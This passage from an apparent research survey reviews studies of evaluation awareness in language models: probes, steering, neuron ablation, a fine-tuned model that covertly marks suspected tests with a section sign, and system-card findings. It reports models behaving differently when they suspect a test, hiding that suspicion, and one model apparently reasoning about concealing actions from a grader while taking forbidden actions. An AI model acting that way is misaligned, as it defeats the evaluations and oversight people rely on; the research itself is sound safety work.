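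The signal seems to start developing in the Olmo models before fine-tuning. The base models already partly separated the two sources of prompts, and fine-tuning on example conversations made the separation clearer. That stage also raised the share of replies hinting at a test from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger. The direction hardly changed afterwards (a cosine of at least 0.998 between later stages), but the larger model's share of hints rose again, to 6.1%, when it learned to reason at length.

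### Recognising, saying and acting

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared six measures across 37 open-weight models. One measure was how well a model classified 500 chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' set. The best model, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, below the 0.819 of human raters. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, but letting it reason first made no reliable difference.

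Much of this apparent recognition was sensitivity to format. On 5,733 prompts that combined exam-style or casual wording with a testing or an ordinary purpose, the highest AUROC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, close to guessing, because it classified most exam-style prompts as tests whatever their purpose.

Nayan and colleagues argue that the internal representation is more robust than the model's answers. After they reworded the SAD prompts, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at classifying them fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while a logistic-regression probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. But the reworded prompts have the same subject matter as the originals, so a probe that had learned which topics come from tests would also score well on them. Difference-of-means probes, built from separate pairs of prompts,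 reached an AUROC of at most 0.86 on SAD. Gemma's 33.8% accuracy is also well below chance for a two-way question, so unless many replies gave neither answer, Gemma could still partly distinguish the two kinds of prompt but tended to swap their labels.

The paper's claim that nearly every model encodes more than it expresses is even weaker, because the paper compares a probe's AUROC on SAD with the model's own AUROC on the chat transcripts. The transcripts are different prompts and may be harder.

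Across models, only one of the 15 correlations between the six measures was statistically significant. The probe's AUROC correlated at −0.11 with the ability to classify transcripts. With about 35 models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.33 to be significant, even before correcting for multiple tests, so the analysis could have missed moderate relationships. Still, the results show that a model's score on one measure is a poor guide to its score on another.

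In the significant correlation (−0.79), models that classified transcripts better tended to change their behaviour less when the researchers reframed a harmful request. Telling models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. If models behaved better only because they thought they were in a test, the second statement should have raised compliance. Both statements may have made the request sound more serious, so it is unclear whether the correlation means that models which recognise tests behave more consistently.

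When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers at once, pushing it towards "evaluation" unexpectedly made it comply with more harmful requests, and pushing it towards "deployment" made it comply with fewer. The share of successful attacks changed by 7.5 percentage points, and random directions had no such effect. Other studies, including Feng and colleagues', associate evaluation awareness with more refusals, so the effect of an "evaluation" direction on safety evidently depends on the model or on how the direction is found.

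### What happens when the remarks disappear

A model that says it is in a test and then refuses may be refusing because of that remark, or the remark and the refusal may share a cause inside the model. To test this in QwQ-32B, Feng and colleagues compared the activity of individual neurons in sentences that mention a test with their activity in the rest of the reasoning. They then held each of the neurons that differed most at its average value for the rest of the reasoning.

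Holding 5,000 neurons this way cut the share of replies that mentioned tests from 12.6–51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Holding random neurons had little effect. To check whether the internal signal also weakened, the researchers used a probe trained on SAD with Nguyen and colleagues' method. Before the model had begun to reason, holding 30,000 selected neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, while holding 30,000 random ones lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the drop may therefore have nothing to do with recognising tests.

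Refusals fell too, even on questions where QwQ-32B had never mentioned a test. On those questions, the refusal rate dropped from 56.5% to 46.4% with the selected neurons held and to 54.5% with random ones held, so fewer remarks about tests can't explain the drop.

To find out what caused the fall in refusals, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention on the full set of questions while preserving the neurons' contribution to the refusal direction. About half of the fall (48–57%) came through that contribution. At most 4–10% came from the loss of remarks about tests, and this share was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The remaining 39–47% could reflect weaker unverbalised awareness or any other internal change. Remarks about tests therefore seem to have little effect on refusal in this model. The result also makes it harder to interpret experiments in which researchers suppress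 an "awareness" signal and behaviour gets worse, because the suppressed components may affect behaviour directly.

### A model trained to mark suspected tests

None of these studies could check whether a model had recognised a particular prompt as a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to make this possible in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most of the model's reasoning about tests and the sign. The resulting model marks suspected tests with a symbol that an ordinary judge would not understand.

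How often the sign appears depends strongly on whether the model is told it is being evaluated. The sign appeared in 5.0% of replies to harmful requests from HarmBench, but in 94.3% when the system prompt stated that the model was under evaluation. When the prompt stated that it was not, the rate was below 1% on every dataset with reported results. With no statement either way, the sign appeared in 99.7% of replies to MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and in 14.8% of replies to WildChat.

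However, the sign doesn't mark every kind of suspicion. Its use correlated with the original model's remarks that a prompt looked like a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but not with its remarks that someone was testing its intentions (−0.09). In one set of simulated agent scenarios, the original model made the second kind of remark in 13.5% of replies. The trained model used the sign in 0.2% of replies, and in 0.4% when told that it was being evaluated. The sign's absence is therefore weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

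Donnelly and colleagues used the sign to test three ways of reading activations. They built all three on the original model so that none of them could learn what the sign meant. One was a set of ten linear probes, and another was an activation oracle like the one tried on models with hidden goals.

The third was the Jacobian Lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words an activation would make the model more likely to produce. It does so by replacing all the later layers with a single matrix. Leaving out rescaling, the scores for the words are

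logits ≈ U J_ℓ h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, U holds the model's output weights, and J_ℓ is the average Jacobian, which records how much each number in the final activation changes when a number at layer ℓ changes slightly. Donnelly and colleagues compared the probability that the lens gave to words about evaluation with the probability it gave to words about deployment.

The table shows how well the best version of each method predicted the sign from activations just before the model began to reason. EvalAwareBench and Triggers are sets of prompts for studying evaluation awareness, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

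| AUROC | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The researchers conclude that none of the methods is reliable, and the table may even overstate their performance, since it shows the versions that did best on these same datasets. The BBH results mean little because the prompts there begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The oracle's special training also seems to have added little. Without it, the original model had a median of 0.362 on the same question, or about 0.64 with the scores reversed.

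These failures don't prove that the activations lack the information. When the researchers sampled new replies to the same prompt, they got consistent results, so the prompt largely determines whether the sign appears, and the activations must encode this somehow. But fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents tests, so directions from the original model may no longer match. A probe trained on the fine-tuned model's own signs would find the information more easily, but it might detect only that the model is going to write a section sign.

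One of the ten probes used 16 prompt pairs from work by Hua and colleagues, the same source that Heidari and colleagues used. It predicted the sign on WildChat no better than chance (AUROC 0.477). But Donnelly and colleagues raised the rate of signs on WildChat from 14.8% to 37.5% by steering with the probe's direction at six layers, and lowered it to 0.9% by steering the opposite way. Two studies have now found that this type of direction influences how models signal a test but hardly predicts when they do so. This is probably because the pairs state outright who is talking to the model. The direction may represent being told about an evaluator. If so, adding it would affect the output, but it would be absent when the model infers a test from how a question looks.

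### What developers report about deployed models

Some evidence that models can recognise tests without mentioning them comes from asking them, rather than from reading their activations. Donnelly and colleagues describe a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet the rate of unprompted remarks about being evaluated fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A drop in such remarks therefore doesn't show that a model recognises fewer tests, although asking may have prompted some of the recognition.

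Anthropic has also inferred that a model was aware of being tested from its remarks, without reading its activations. A passage of the Claude Haiku 4.5 card, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, explains why the company left out most results from three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail. Haiku had often said that the scenarios were tests. Because the prompts were all variants of those three, Anthropic reasonably expected that Haiku also recognised the tests when it did not say so.

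Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes probes for evaluation awareness in the model's activations and attempts to suppress that awareness. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features that Anthropic associated with "fake or suspicious content" and with AI safety grew stronger during training, and they were active while the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Suppressing them made the model mention tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

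This is consistent with the model misbehaving less because it recognised tests. But Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the suppressed features could also have affected its behaviour directly. A feature for suspicious content might make a model cautious about a dubious email even if it never suspected a test. The feature labels are also researchers' interpretations of what activates each feature, and Anthropic was examining its own model.

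Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview goes further and reports how often the model was aware of a test but didn't mention it. The company used an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe activations in words so that a second model can reconstruct them from the description. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, gives the following breakdown of turns in Anthropic's behavioural tests.

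| Evidence of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous reading from activations | 9.4% |
| Activations only | 6.5% |
| Text only | 0.8% |
| Both activations and text | 0.3% |

On these figures, the activations clearly indicated awareness in 6.8% of turns, and the text mentioned it in only about one in 23 of those turns. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial wiki page, quotes a higher figure from the card, about 29% of transcripts. Both figures can be right, since a transcript has many turns and counts if just one of them indicates awareness.

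The rows for text help check the method, because they include cases in which the model said outright that it might be in a test. It did so in 1.1% of turns, and the activation reading also showed this suspicion in only about a quarter of those, or 0.3% of all turns. That overlap is around four times what chance would produce, so the two measures are related. But the method misses most of the awareness that the model states openly, so it may also miss much of what the model doesn't state, in which case 6.5% would be too low. Errors in the other direction are just as possible, because the verbaliser writes fluent descriptions and could add a suspicion that the activation doesn't contain. The estimate also depends heavily on where Anthropic drew the line, because the ambiguous turns outnumber the clear ones.

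The same card reports signs of concealment. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of notes, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on activations about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic labelled some of its features "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, such features were active while the model took actions it was not supposed to take. In one training episode, the readings indicated that the model was reasoning about how to hide its actions from the grader, but none of that reasoning appeared in its scratchpad.

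These are individual episodes that Anthropic found and interpreted, so they show that such concealment may occur, but not how often. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model. Still, the grader episode is better evidence of a disagreement than a reading of "test" alone, because the training record shows what the model did, and researchers can check whether those actions fit the hidden plan that the readings describe.
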